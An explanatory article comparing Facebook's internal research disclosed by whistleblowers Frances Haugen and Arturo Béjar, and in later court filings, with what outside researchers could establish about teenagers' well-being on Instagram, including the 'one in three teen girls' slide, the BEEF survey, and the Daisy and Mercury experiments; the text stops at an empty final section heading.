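# Internal platform research revealed by whistleblowers compared with what outside researchers could establish

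## What was leaked in 2021 and what outsiders could see at the time

Social media companies do a lot of research on their own users. They run surveys, test changes on some users and share the results internally, but seldom publish them. Academics and journalists study the same platforms from outside, but much of the information they want is in records that only the companies hold. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave regulators, Congress and the press thousands of pages of the company's internal research and staff discussions. Her disclosure let people compare what Facebook had learned about itself with what outsiders had been able to establish on the same questions.

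The company Facebook owned Instagram and WhatsApp as well as the Facebook social network. It renamed itself Meta in October 2021, in the middle of the affair. The *Wall Street Journal* called its series on the documents the Facebook Files. The same documents became known as the Facebook Papers once other news outlets, and later public archives, had copies.

### Haugen and the documents

Haugen has a degree in electrical and computer engineering and a Harvard MBA. From 2006 she worked as a product manager at Google, Pinterest, Yelp and then Facebook, mostly on systems that rank or recommend content. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the transcript of her *60 Minutes* interview, she said she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories and took the Facebook job in 2019 on condition that she could work against misinformation. She joined Civic Integrity, a team that dealt with risks to elections,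 and later moved to counter-espionage. Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity after the November 2020 US election. The company says it distributed the team's work to other units, but Haugen says she then stopped trusting it to spend what safety required. She left in May 2021.

Facebook's employees posted research and commented on it on Workplace, an internal network almost identical to the public Facebook. According to Frances Haugen's lawyers, whose account appears in Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021), she opened the pages while working from home during the pandemic and photographed her screen with a phone. Downloads or screenshots would have been more likely to arouse suspicion. The lawyers also said that a large share of the workforce could open most or all of these documents, regardless of team. The leak therefore consists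 largely of material that Facebook's staff shared with one another. Haugen presumably could not reach papers that only lawyers or a few executives could open.

She also chose the documents with a purpose, telling CBS that she needed to "get out enough that no one can question that this is real". Counts of the material vary by source and unit. CBS reported tens of thousands of pages, the technology site Gizmodo more than 1,300 documents, and a Harvard group that received its own copy about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents. Most of the files are photographs of a screen, and one document can span many photographs.

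The documents cover many subjects, but most of the news coverage focused on a few. One group concerns the well-being of teenagers on Instagram. Another concerns how the news feed ranked posts, especially after a 2018 change that rewarded comments and reshares. A third concerns moderation, both how much rule-breaking material the company caught and how a programme called XCheck, or cross-check, shielded many prominent accounts from ordinary enforcement.

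### How they reached the public

The *Journal* was the first to publish, starting in mid-September 2021, and did not name its source. Its reporters worked from the documents and from interviews with current and former employees. The story that drew the most attention in Congress was *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021). Facebook replied that the *Journal* had got the research wrong, and released two of the studies itself shortly before a Senate hearing at the end of the month.

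Haugen's lawyers, from a non-profit group called Whistleblower Aid, filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. Protecting teenagers or elections is not part of the SEC's job, so each complaint compares the company's public statements with internal documents and alleges that the differences misled investors. Besides the subjects already mentioned, the complaints cover the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, ethnic violence abroad, human trafficking and the counting of users for advertisers. Just Security, a law and policy site, reviewed all eight and concluded that any case against Facebook would depend on whether its statements were false and whether they mattered to investors. Such a complaint can succeed without proof that Instagram harmed anyone, so the complaints do not by themselves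 establish harm. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC* (Popovich, 2022) reported two more filings the following February, both on misinformation.

Going to the SEC also gave Haugen legal protection. US law bars companies from retaliating against employees who report possible securities violations to the SEC or Congress, and lets whistleblowers collect 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalties. Syracuse Law Review's *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?* pointed out that this protection does not extend to giving documents to a newspaper. In principle, Facebook could therefore have sued her for giving them to the *Journal*. Her lawyers maintained that everything she did was lawful.

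In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to request the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with six pages that included none of its own studies, and said it kept such work confidential so that staff could speak frankly. Haugen revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified two days later before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee (*Protecting Kids Online*, 2023). She spent much of her opening statement on access to Facebook's data, and less on particular findings than the headlines suggest. She said that overseeing Facebook from outside was like regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she asked for "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook".

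The wider press got its copies through Congress. Haugen's legal team gave the SEC an unredacted set and Congress a redacted one, which a consortium of news organisations obtained. According to an Associated Press explainer in The Columbian, the consortium had 17 American members, and a separate European group worked from the same files. They agreed to start publishing at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 25 October, which left time to read the material and put questions to Facebook. The redactions made the research harder to judge because they removed the names of junior employees. As Cameron and Wodinsky noted in *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It's a Lot*, this meant reporters could not call a memo's author to ask about it.

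Scholars had less access to the leaked documents than reporters did. In November 2021, a group of academics complained in Slate's *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021) that social media researchers still could not see them. Judging from the few examples then public, they thought most of the documents were slide-deck summaries and staff discussions. They asked whether fuller write-ups existed, with research designs and statistical appendices.

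Two archives gradually opened the material up. Gizmodo (2021) announced that it would publish as much as possible, with a committee of outside experts to help protect private individuals and avoid giving criminals and spies a guide to Facebook's defences. The first batch came out in April 2022, and the dated entries listed by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* add up to 180 documents by June 2023, about one in seven of the total they give. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, which had received its copy anonymously in November 2021, opened it to the public as FBarchive on 18 October 2023, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *Introducing FBarchive*. The archive is searchable, needs only a free account and includes a glossary of company jargon. A researcher with no contacts in the press or in government had to wait about two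 years from the first *Journal* story to search a large part of the collection.

### What Facebook's own researchers had to work with

The basic material inside any large platform is log data, which automatically records what each user saw and did, and for how long. It covers every user and does not depend on anyone's memory.

Logs don't record how people feel, so the company also asked users. The Instagram research that Wells and colleagues describe began with focus groups, online surveys and diary studies, in which participants keep a running record of their experience. In 2021 it grew to include surveys of tens of thousands of people. The researchers linked each person's answers to company data on how long that person had spent on Instagram and what had appeared there, which no outside pollster could do.

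Facebook could also run experiments. In an A/B test, the company shows a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Because users are assigned at random, the change is the most likely explanation for any lasting difference between the groups. News feed engineers told a *Washington Post* journalist in 2015 that they put every proposed change through such tests, along with surveys and focus groups, according to The Day's *Facebook keeps researching its own harms*. In a related method, the holdout, the company withholds a change from a small group for a long period so that slower effects have time to appear. Gizmodo's list of published documents includes "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout" and "Maximum Integrity Holdout", "integrity" being Facebook's word for its work against abuse.

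The same list also includes memos about what to do: launch announcements, plans to change the metrics teams used to judge their own success, and a discussion of enforcement options that records Zuckerberg's feedback. Unlike a study, documents like these can show who knew of a finding and what the company decided afterwards.

The insiders still could not see everything. A platform has no log of what a teenager does after closing the app, and two of Facebook's researchers told the *Journal* that they struggled to work out which users were at greatest risk.

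### What an outside researcher had

Haugen contrasted Facebook with Google in her testimony. Anyone can download Google's search results and write a paper about them, and people do. Facebook assembles a different feed for each user, so there is no common page to collect.

Outsiders could collect public posts, which left out what people shared with friends or in closed groups. *How much research shared on Facebook happens outside of public pages* (Enkhbayar, Haustein and colleagues, 2019) gives this difficulty as one reason why scholars who track how scientific papers circulate online had neglected Facebook. Outsiders could also search a public archive of political advertisements, which showed who had paid for them (Reuters, *Facebook launches searchable archive of US political ads*, 2018).

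Some projects recorded the pages that Facebook displayed to users. In 2021 the company hampered this collection by adding superfluous elements to the code of its pages, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which was summarising an article by the news site The Markup. The added code also caused trouble for the screen readers that blind people use. The same year Facebook shut out Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher who studied advertising and misinformation on the platform. The Next Web's *Researcher banned from Facebook beseeches Congress to regulate social media* (2021) reports that she asked lawmakers to set data requirements and to give researchers legal protection.

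A university could recruit its own panel of users and survey them, once or over several years, but it could not check their answers against the platform's logs. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, cited the gap between the time people report spending online and the time they actually spend as a reason to doubt such research. The criticism is fair, but his company held the records that would have solved the problem. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute, whose group's work Facebook executives liked to quote in public, told the *Journal* that people talked about Instagram like a drug, "but we can't study the active ingredient".

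That left researchers with data the company chose to release. Through a partnership called Social Science One, approved academics could use a dataset on web links people shared on Facebook. The company had added random noise to the data to protect individuals. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), for example, uses this dataset. A second partnership concerned the 2020 election. The academics who wrote in Slate, one of whom helped lead the election project, called both projects important and necessary, but said that since 2016 Facebook had eliminated or greatly restricted most other academic access. Representative Bill Foster, opening a House hearing on the subject in September 2021, said that companies could withdraw access at any time.

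### Three questions to ask of a leaked finding

Platforms had far more data than outside researchers, but only some of the internal slides showed things outsiders could never have known. Three questions help to identify those slides and to decide how much to rely on a given document.

Outsiders could use a questionnaire to ask teenagers how an app made them feel. Wells and colleagues mention two high-school students who surveyed 98 of their peers for a science competition. Matching the answers to what each person had seen requires log data, and randomly assigning people different feeds normally requires control of the product. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025), a proposal for measuring platforms from inside and outside in parallel, argues that outside researchers could test the effect of a new feature on any outcome they could observe without platform data, provided they knew when the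 company introduced the feature and to whom.

If outside researchers had already established a leaked finding, the leak is mainly news about the company, because it shows that staff had similar evidence. If outside studies had reached a different answer, someone has to compare the methods, and a short slide deck may not contain enough detail for that. Internal research can also be too narrow. On the false claims of fraud in the 2020 election, the academics in Slate pointed to existing Harvard research that covered television and political leaders as well as social media. Facebook's logs would contain little about what people watched on cable.

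A report of a randomised test can show an effect. A survey in which users blame the app for their troubles shows what users think is the cause, and they may be right. After 6 January, employees wrote on Workplace that Facebook had helped cause the riot. Those posts are good evidence of opinion inside the company and of what managers could have read, which may be enough for a complaint about misleading investors. But they do not show how much Facebook contributed to the riot, and the Slate academics thought it was hard to tell from the reporting. Facebook's own researchers had similar reservations about the Instagram work, telling the *Journal* that it was unclear whether some findings were causal and that some of the samples were small.

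## Surveys of teenagers' well-being

The Instagram research, which consists mostly of surveys, drew more attention than any other part of the leak. Facebook's researchers asked users how they felt, what had happened to them on the app and whether they thought Instagram had made things better or worse. The number that became famous came from fewer than 150 girls, although some of the surveys had tens of thousands of respondents.

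### "One in three teen girls"

In November 2019 Instagram's well-being team shared an internal slide deck called "Hard Life Moments". The team had surveyed 22,410 users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021), a psychologist's compilation of the leaked slides. One slide was titled "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

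The comments Facebook added when it released *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explain how respondents came to be asked about Instagram's effect on them. Each respondent first answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about difficulties such as sleep problems, loneliness or body image. These questions covered any part of life in the previous 30 days, so a girl who had never felt bad on Instagram could still say yes. Anyone who reported a difficulty then got follow-up questions about one they had named. The researchers asked only in these follow-ups whether Instagram had made the difficulty better, made it worse or had no effect. Across all six countries, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered that question about body image.

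*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021), gives the full result behind the "one in three" figure. Of the girls who had reported body image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better, 45.5% said it had no effect, and the remaining 32.5% said it made them feel worse.

To get the share of all girls surveyed, we multiply 32.5% by the share who reported a body image problem. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the leaked studies, reports that over half of all users had body image problems and that these were more common among teenagers than adults. It gives no separate figure for girls. If half the girls had such a problem, then about 16% of all girls, or one in six, said Instagram made it worse. If three quarters did, the share is about 24%. The true share for this sample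 is probably between the two. Reading the slide's title as a statement about all teenage girls therefore overstates the result by at least a third, and perhaps by a factor of two.

The number is also imprecise, because it represents fewer than 50 girls out of a group of fewer than 150. Even a proper random sample of that group's size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, and this sample was not properly random. Girls whose only difficulty was body image were certain to get the body image questions, but those who had also named four other difficulties had roughly a one-in-five chance, so girls with many troubles were underrepresented. Facebook did not correct for this or for the people who ignored the survey. If girls with many troubles were more likely to blame Instagram, the published figure is too low. The choice of countries may also have lowered it, since a later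 Facebook survey found that appearance comparison was worse in countries such as the US, Britain and Australia, and only one of those was in this sample.

The *Journal* article did include the condition, although Facebook blamed the newspaper for the confusion. Wells and colleagues wrote that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues". A reader could easily miss those words, so Raychoudhury had some reason to complain that the distinction was not explicit. But the slide's own title omitted the condition, and many later retellings repeated the title.

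Facebook's rebuttal was inconsistent about what the survey could show. In its comments on the deck, Facebook repeatedly said that the survey could not support claims about cause and effect. Yet Raychoudhury wrote that the same slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". Her evidence was that on 11 of 12 difficulties, more girls said Instagram had made things better than worse. For loneliness, 51% said better and 13% said worse; for sadness, the figures were 57% and 9%. These answers come from the same kind of question as the body image result, so any doubt about whether girls can reliably judge Instagram's effect on their body image also applies to their judgments about loneliness.

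A second leaked study from 2019, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", combined focus groups of 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles with an online survey of about 2,500 in Britain and the United States. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British and 6% of the American respondents said the thoughts had started on Instagram. Fairplay's summary attributes both percentages to teenagers in general. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) traced the figures to 16 people, about 0.6% of everyone surveyed, which Facebook rounded to 1%. That share is small but not negligible, because about 22 million American teenagers were opening Instagram every day.

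The statement that teenagers "blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" came from the 40 people in the focus groups. Facebook had recruited most of them around themes such as low self-esteem, negative mood and loneliness. The finding that troubled teenagers raised the subject without prompting is useful, but a group chosen this way cannot show how common the opinion was.

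### Surveys with a broader base

Facebook had better surveys than these, but they got less attention. An internal document from February 2021 reports a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries about comparing their appearance with others'. Its results describe teenage girls in general, not only girls who had already reported a problem.

According to Fairplay's summary, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram, against 33% of all users. Girls were also more likely to say they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance (37%, against 26% of all users). And 34% of girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect.

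The figure of more than one in three teenage girls is defensible, and Facebook's main objection to the 2019 slide does not apply to it. Unlike the slide, it measures how many girls often saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. A girl may recover from such posts within minutes, so her answer does not show that her body image got worse over time. The same survey found that 32% of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance in general and 44% about their weight, whatever the cause. About 23% of all users often or always saw posts that made them feel better about their bodies.

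The most distinctive leaked survey is from March and April 2020. About 100,000 people in nine countries answered a first round of questions on social comparison, and about 15,000 answered a second. Facebook combined their answers with records of how long they had spent in each part of the app, how many likes they had seen on posts and how much of what they saw came from celebrities. People who saw more celebrity posts in the main feed reported more negative social comparison, meaning they felt worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others. In Stories, the short-lived posts that sit apart from the feed, people who saw more celebrity content reported less negative comparison. The researchers attributed this to the less polished style of Stories and the lack of like counts there.

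This is still a correlation, and someone who already compares herself with others a lot may choose to follow more celebrities. But it is much more useful than a correlation between total screen time and mood, because it involves a specific part of the product that the company could change. The researchers suggested letting people hide celebrities for a while. No outside researcher could have done this analysis in 2020.

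### What outside researchers had found

Outside researchers could survey teenagers about social media as well as Facebook could, sometimes with better samples. NPR describes a 2021 study by Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, that used a nationally representative sample of young Americans and a recognised depression scale. When they felt depressed, stressed or anxious, 43% of respondents said that using social media usually made them feel better, 17% said it usually made them feel worse, and the rest saw no difference.

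More recent polls are less favourable. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of American teenage girls said social media made them feel worse about their own lives, compared with 20% of boys. A quarter of the girls said it harmed their mental health, and half said it hurt their sleep. However, 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to what was happening in their friends' lives.

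Pew's 34% is close to the 37% in Facebook's survey of 50,590 people. The questions differ, and Pew asked about all social media in one country, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a competent pollster could have found out most of what the leaked opinion surveys contained.

Academics mostly measured teenagers' well-being and their time on screens or social media separately instead, then looked for a relationship. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine and Duke University, co-wrote a study of 2,100 young adolescents that found little evidence of a population-level link, apart from a small increase in behaviour problems. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analysed three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents, and repeated the analysis in thousands of defensible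 ways so that the result would not depend on one choice of method. It found a negative relationship, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

Much of this work relies on people's own estimates of their screen time, the weakness Mosseri had pointed to. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (2021), Parry, Davidson, Sewall and colleagues combined studies that had both self-reports and logs. The average correlation between the two was only about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the estimates were rarely accurate.

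Errors of that size can make a real relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors are random, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by 0.38. The 0.4% that Orben and Przybylski found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Dividing by 0.38 gives about 0.17, which would account for about 3% of the variation in well-being, still a small share but seven times as large. This calculation is only an illustration, because the errors may not be random. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than happy ones do, the published relationship is too strong.

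Even an accurate measure of screen time counts an hour of messages from friends the same as an hour of weight-loss videos, and Facebook's own 2020 results suggest that the kind of content matters. An average can also hide larger effects on a small group. Rideout's work suggests that social media has larger effects, both good and bad, on the minority of teenagers who are severely depressed. If such a group makes up 5% of teenagers, a study of 2,000 will include about 100 of them, and fewer if the most troubled are less willing to take part. Researchers who recruit a panel usually know little about the people who refused. Facebook had usage records for the users who ignored its surveys and could have used them to adjust its results, but in "Hard Life Moments" it did not.

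Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch think it is a mistake to emphasize averages. They say openly that they are making the case for the prosecution. They would judge a product by whether it harms a substantial share of young people, even if most report benefits. Teenagers would probably report benefits from alcohol too. This seems like the right standard for judging whether a product is safe. But it relies heavily on what the unhappy minority say caused their unhappiness, and critics of the leaked surveys doubted that teenagers could know.

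### Can teenagers tell what is making them unhappy?

Within weeks of the first *Journal* stories, several researchers objected that Facebook had asked teenagers to diagnose themselves. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie, writing in UnHerd, pointed out that people who blamed Instagram for their unhappiness could be mistaken, as could the larger number who said it made them happier or had no effect. Odgers told NPR that teenagers constantly hear from adults and the media that their phones are bad for them. Most say yes when asked whether social media harms them, but when her team compared their use with separate measures of well-being, it found little or no connection.

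The objection is strong for questions about something slow and complicated, such as what caused a depression, because a teenager cannot know how she would have felt without the app. It is weaker for immediate reactions, because a girl can notice as it happens that a particular kind of photo makes her feel worse about her body. Outside research gives such reports some support. Snopes' *Facebook Knew for 1 1/2 years Instagram Is Bad for Teens* (2021) includes a researcher's account of work in which just taking a selfie to post later made teenage girls feel worse about how they looked to others. Odgers's findings also don't show that the girls were wrong. Her team looked for a link between the amount of use and well-being across a whole population, where harm to some girls could coexist with benefit to others.

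Teenagers can report some harms, such as receiving a sexual message from a stranger in the past week, without having to work out the effect on their mental health. Haidt and Rausch distinguish these direct harms from indirect ones such as depression, and say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience direct harms on the major platforms every year. The best evidence on how often direct harms happened on Instagram came from a second whistleblower, two years after Haugen's disclosure.

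### Bad experiences in the past week

Arturo Béjar was a director of engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, where he led efforts to keep users safe. He returned to Instagram as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023 he disclosed a set of documents, along with a guide to reading them, in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023). The most important documents concern a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

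Facebook already ran a regular survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey), which asked people whether they had recently come across problems such as bullying, nudity or hate speech. It focused on behaviour that broke the company's rules. Béjar's team thought much of what upset people was allowed, and wanted to count that too. For example, someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen" under a post by Béjar's 16-year-old daughter, which distressed her but did not come close to breaking the rules. According to Instagram's slides, filed in court in January 2024, the new survey's list of issues was drawn from all the channels users had for giving the company feedback.

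Instagram collected the answers between 27 June and 8 July 2021. The survey asked about 22 kinds of bad experience in the previous seven days, a period short enough for most people to remember. The usual count of respondents is 237,923, though the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) puts it at about 269,000. On either count, the sample was far larger than in most outside surveys of teenagers, and large enough to report results for 13-to-15-year-olds separately.

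The first figures to reach Facebook's leadership were too high, for much the same reason as the "one in three" figure. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg that 24.4% of 13-to-15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week, 39.4% had experienced negative comparison and 21.8% had been the target of bullying. Company researchers had given him these numbers. But the survey asked for age only in its second part, and only people who had reported at least one bad experience reached that part. The percentages therefore described 13-to-15-year-olds who had reported a bad experience, not all users of that age.

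Béjar's email says that 51% of all Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week. If the share was about the same among 13-to-15-year-olds, the corrected figure is 24.4% of about half of them, or a little over 12% of the whole group. Béjar later obtained an adjusted figure of 13%, which Haidt and Rausch cite. The correction also lowered the figure for negative comparison from 39.4% to just over a fifth. Béjar explained the mistake himself when he released the documents, which makes the rest of what he says about them easier to trust.

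Even after the correction, 13% of 13-to-15-year-olds reporting unwanted advances in a single week is a lot. According to Afriday News (2023), Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the survey covered users around the world and did not define "unwanted advances" precisely. This is a reasonable point about severity, since the survey could count both a clumsy message from a classmate and an explicit one from an adult stranger without separating them. But even if only a third of the reports met a strict definition, that would still be more than 4% of the age group in one week.

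Memory is another possible source of error. People asked about the past week tend to include earlier experiences because they want to mention them. The TRIPS team knew this and gave respondents a separate option for experiences more than seven days old. Béjar says the historical TRIPS numbers are in the same range as the BEEF results, which is some reassurance that BEEF was not badly inflated.

An outside pollster could also have asked teenagers about unwanted advances, but could not have known how the company responded to them. Béjar wrote in his email that only 1% of people who had a bad experience reported it, and that Facebook took down the content in 2% of those cases. By those figures, it removed content in one of every 5,000 bad experiences. This helps explain how the company could publish low figures for rule-breaking content while half its users said they had had a bad experience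 in the past week. Béjar concluded that enforcing the rules better would not be enough, because most of what hurt people might not break them.

Neither the leaked surveys nor the outside ones showed whether Instagram made teenagers worse off, or by how much. BEEF measured how often bad things happened there, but a girl who is bullied on Instagram may also be bullied at school, and some of the bullying might have happened elsewhere without the app. The surveys that Facebook matched to its logs could show which content was associated with feeling worse, but not whether the content or the feeling came first. Measuring the app's own effect requires a randomised experiment. Haidt and Rausch argue that the scale of harm on Instagram also helps explain why adolescent mental health declined in many Western countries during the 2010s. They accept that this is harder to establish than whether the product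 is safe today, and that present-day surveys cannot settle it alone.

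## Experiments on leaving or changing the platform

Between 2019 and 2020, Facebook ran two randomized experiments to find out whether its apps made people feel worse. Project Daisy was an A/B test that hid the number of likes on posts. Its results became public through Haugen's documents. Project Mercury asked some people to stop using the apps. It became public only in November 2025, in *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms.

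### Hiding the like counts

Teenagers had told Facebook in focus groups that like counts made them anxious. A project called Daisy let people see the like counts on their own posts but hid the counts on everyone else's. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper by Harvard researchers who worked from Haugen's documents, follows the project from its announcement in November 2019 to its launch in May 2021. Daisy was partly meant to help teenagers, but internal documents also describe it as a way to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation.

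About 3,000 people in each condition answered survey questions about comparing themselves with others. The group with hidden counts averaged 0.10 points lower on a five-point scale of negative social comparison.

To compare results like this with those from other questionnaires, researchers divide them by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread around the average. Five-point scales of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one point, so the Daisy effect was probably small, around 0.1 standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle to about the 46th percentile for negative comparison. With 3,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.05 points, which puts the true effect somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15.

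The uncertainty is much greater for teenage girls, the group the public later worried about most. If girls made up a tenth of each condition, there would be about 300 in each, and the margin of error would rise to about 0.16 points. A measured fall of 0.10 points among them would then be compatible with no effect or with a fall more than twice as large.

The scores also describe only the people who answered the survey. Even with random assignment, the two groups' answers are comparable only if hiding likes did not change who responded. In Daisy it may have, because the Harvard paper reports that people used Instagram less when the counts were hidden. If the users who cared most about likes used the app less and missed the survey, the remaining respondents would seem less troubled by comparing themselves with others, even if nobody's feelings had changed. A modest shift of this kind could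 produce a difference of a tenth of a point.

An effect of this size could still matter across a whole platform, and hiding a number costs a company unusually little. In Facebook's survey of 100,000 people, about one in ten said they experienced negative comparison on Instagram often or always. If a change lowered everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, that share would fall from 10% to about 8.4%. Among the 22 million American teenagers who opened Instagram every day, about 360,000 fewer would experience negative comparison that often. This assumes that teenagers respond like everyone else and that all scores move by the same amount, neither of which the test established.

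Daisy produced no detectable change in overall well-being. "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," employees wrote on a 2020 slide for Zuckerberg, which Screenagers, the website of a documentary project about children and screens, quotes from the *Journal*. This is consistent with the fall in negative comparison, because the resulting change in well-being could have been too small to detect. If lowering someone's negative comparison by a full standard deviation raised their well-being by 0.3, Daisy's 0.1 would raise it by 0.03, and a test of this size could not reliably detect anything below about 0.07. The *Journal*'s summary, that hiding likes didn't improve life for teens, therefore goes a little further than the slide. The Harvard paper's summary errs in the other direction by crediting Daisy with positive effects on teenagers' well-being. Its evidence is that users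 in the test said they had noticed "positive impacts on themselves, and on others".

Facebook could measure the effect on its business much more precisely, because it had log data for everyone in the test. On Instagram, ad clicks fell by 0.92%, with a margin of error of 0.30 points, while the number of ads people saw barely changed. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the loss may have been anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2%. A separate test on Facebook, limited to Australia, found a smaller drop in clicks, and its revenue estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

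The company's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram. They called the case for it "a judgment call" and cited the warm response from policymakers, the press and academics. They advised dropping it on Facebook, where older users were not very worried about likes. Teenagers had responded similarly on both apps, but they made up only about 5% of Facebook's users. Instagram was due to get the change on 3 March 2020, but the launch did not happen. A later document discussed whether to go ahead with Daisy or block it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. When Instagram released it 14 months after the planned date, hiding the counts was optional and off by default.

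The Harvard researchers conclude that commercial interests won. The revenue figures and the later document make this plausible, but users had also complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular, and an optional setting is a reasonable response to that. Because the setting is optional, few people get whatever benefit the test found, and those who do may get less of it. One participant liked the idea that nobody else would see when a post had flopped, which only works if other people's screens hide the count too.

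Outsiders knew about the test but not the results. The Screenagers author had looked for them over the following years without success.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Facebook planned a broader experiment, Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen as its partner. Researchers would ask randomly chosen people to stop using both Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare their political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and everyday social contact with those of people who carried on as normal. They intended to combine surveys with log data from both apps and records of phone use, which would show who had really quit and what they did instead. In internal messages quoted in the brief, staff described Mercury as "one of our first causal approaches" and its design as "of much higher quality" than the outside literature.

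The only result made public is from a pilot and appears on a slide dated September 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. It is unclear from the lawyers' quotation whether this is compared with before they stopped or with other people.

News accounts disagree about the study because they confuse the planned study with the pilot. The first Reuters report, as carried in The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), describes a 2020 project in which people deactivated both apps. A later version, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook. Other accounts date the study to 2019, and *Mountains of Evidence*, a post in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes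 users giving up both apps for a month as if that had happened. The brief resolves most of this. The design dates from 2019 and called for a month without Facebook and Instagram, while the reported result comes from a week without Facebook and appeared on a slide in 2020. Nothing in the brief shows that the month-long study took place.

The lawyers say that Meta halted the project but don't name who made the decision. The company's reason at the time was that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased what participants reported. Some people inside the company disagreed. One employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee worried that if the company didn't publish a bad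 result and it leaked, the company would look like tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes.

LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied in a series of posts. Stone said the company had designed the study specifically to overcome expectation effects, the changes people report because they expect them. The pilot was meant to test whether the design worked. It did not, he said, "and that is the reason this study did not continue". In his account, the pilot showed only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" after they stopped, which agreed with public research but revealed nothing about the platform's own effect.

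Stopping a study because its pilot failed is normal, and Stone's explanation may be true. But the pattern he describes would not show that expectations caused the improvement, because people whom Facebook makes miserable are also more likely to believe that it is bad for them. If they felt better after a week away, it could be because they expected to or because Facebook had been harming them. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to vary expectations independently, for example by telling randomly chosen participants that most people feel worse after quitting.

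The case against Meta also has gaps. The lawyers' account of the pilot omits the number of participants, their ages and the effect sizes. If 400 people took part, half in each group, only a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations or more would have been statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. A reliable test for an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would need more than 4,000 people in each group.

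In November 2025 the underlying documents were not public. Meta had moved to strike them, though Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. The court set a hearing for January 2026. The After Babel post, published ahead of the 2026 World Happiness Report, announced a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that had become public through leaks and litigation. Its account of Mercury still relied on the sentences the lawyers had quoted.

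A December 2020 memo described in the brief suggests that Facebook's staff were also learning from outside researchers. In it, a company data scientist listed evidence that users had trouble with self-control, including an experiment in which a one-month break from Facebook improved well-being. The lawyers treat the memo as part of Meta's internal research, but the data scientist was probably citing a well-known academic experiment published that year, which lasted four weeks. The only Mercury result the lawyers report is from one week.

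### What outside and joint experiments found

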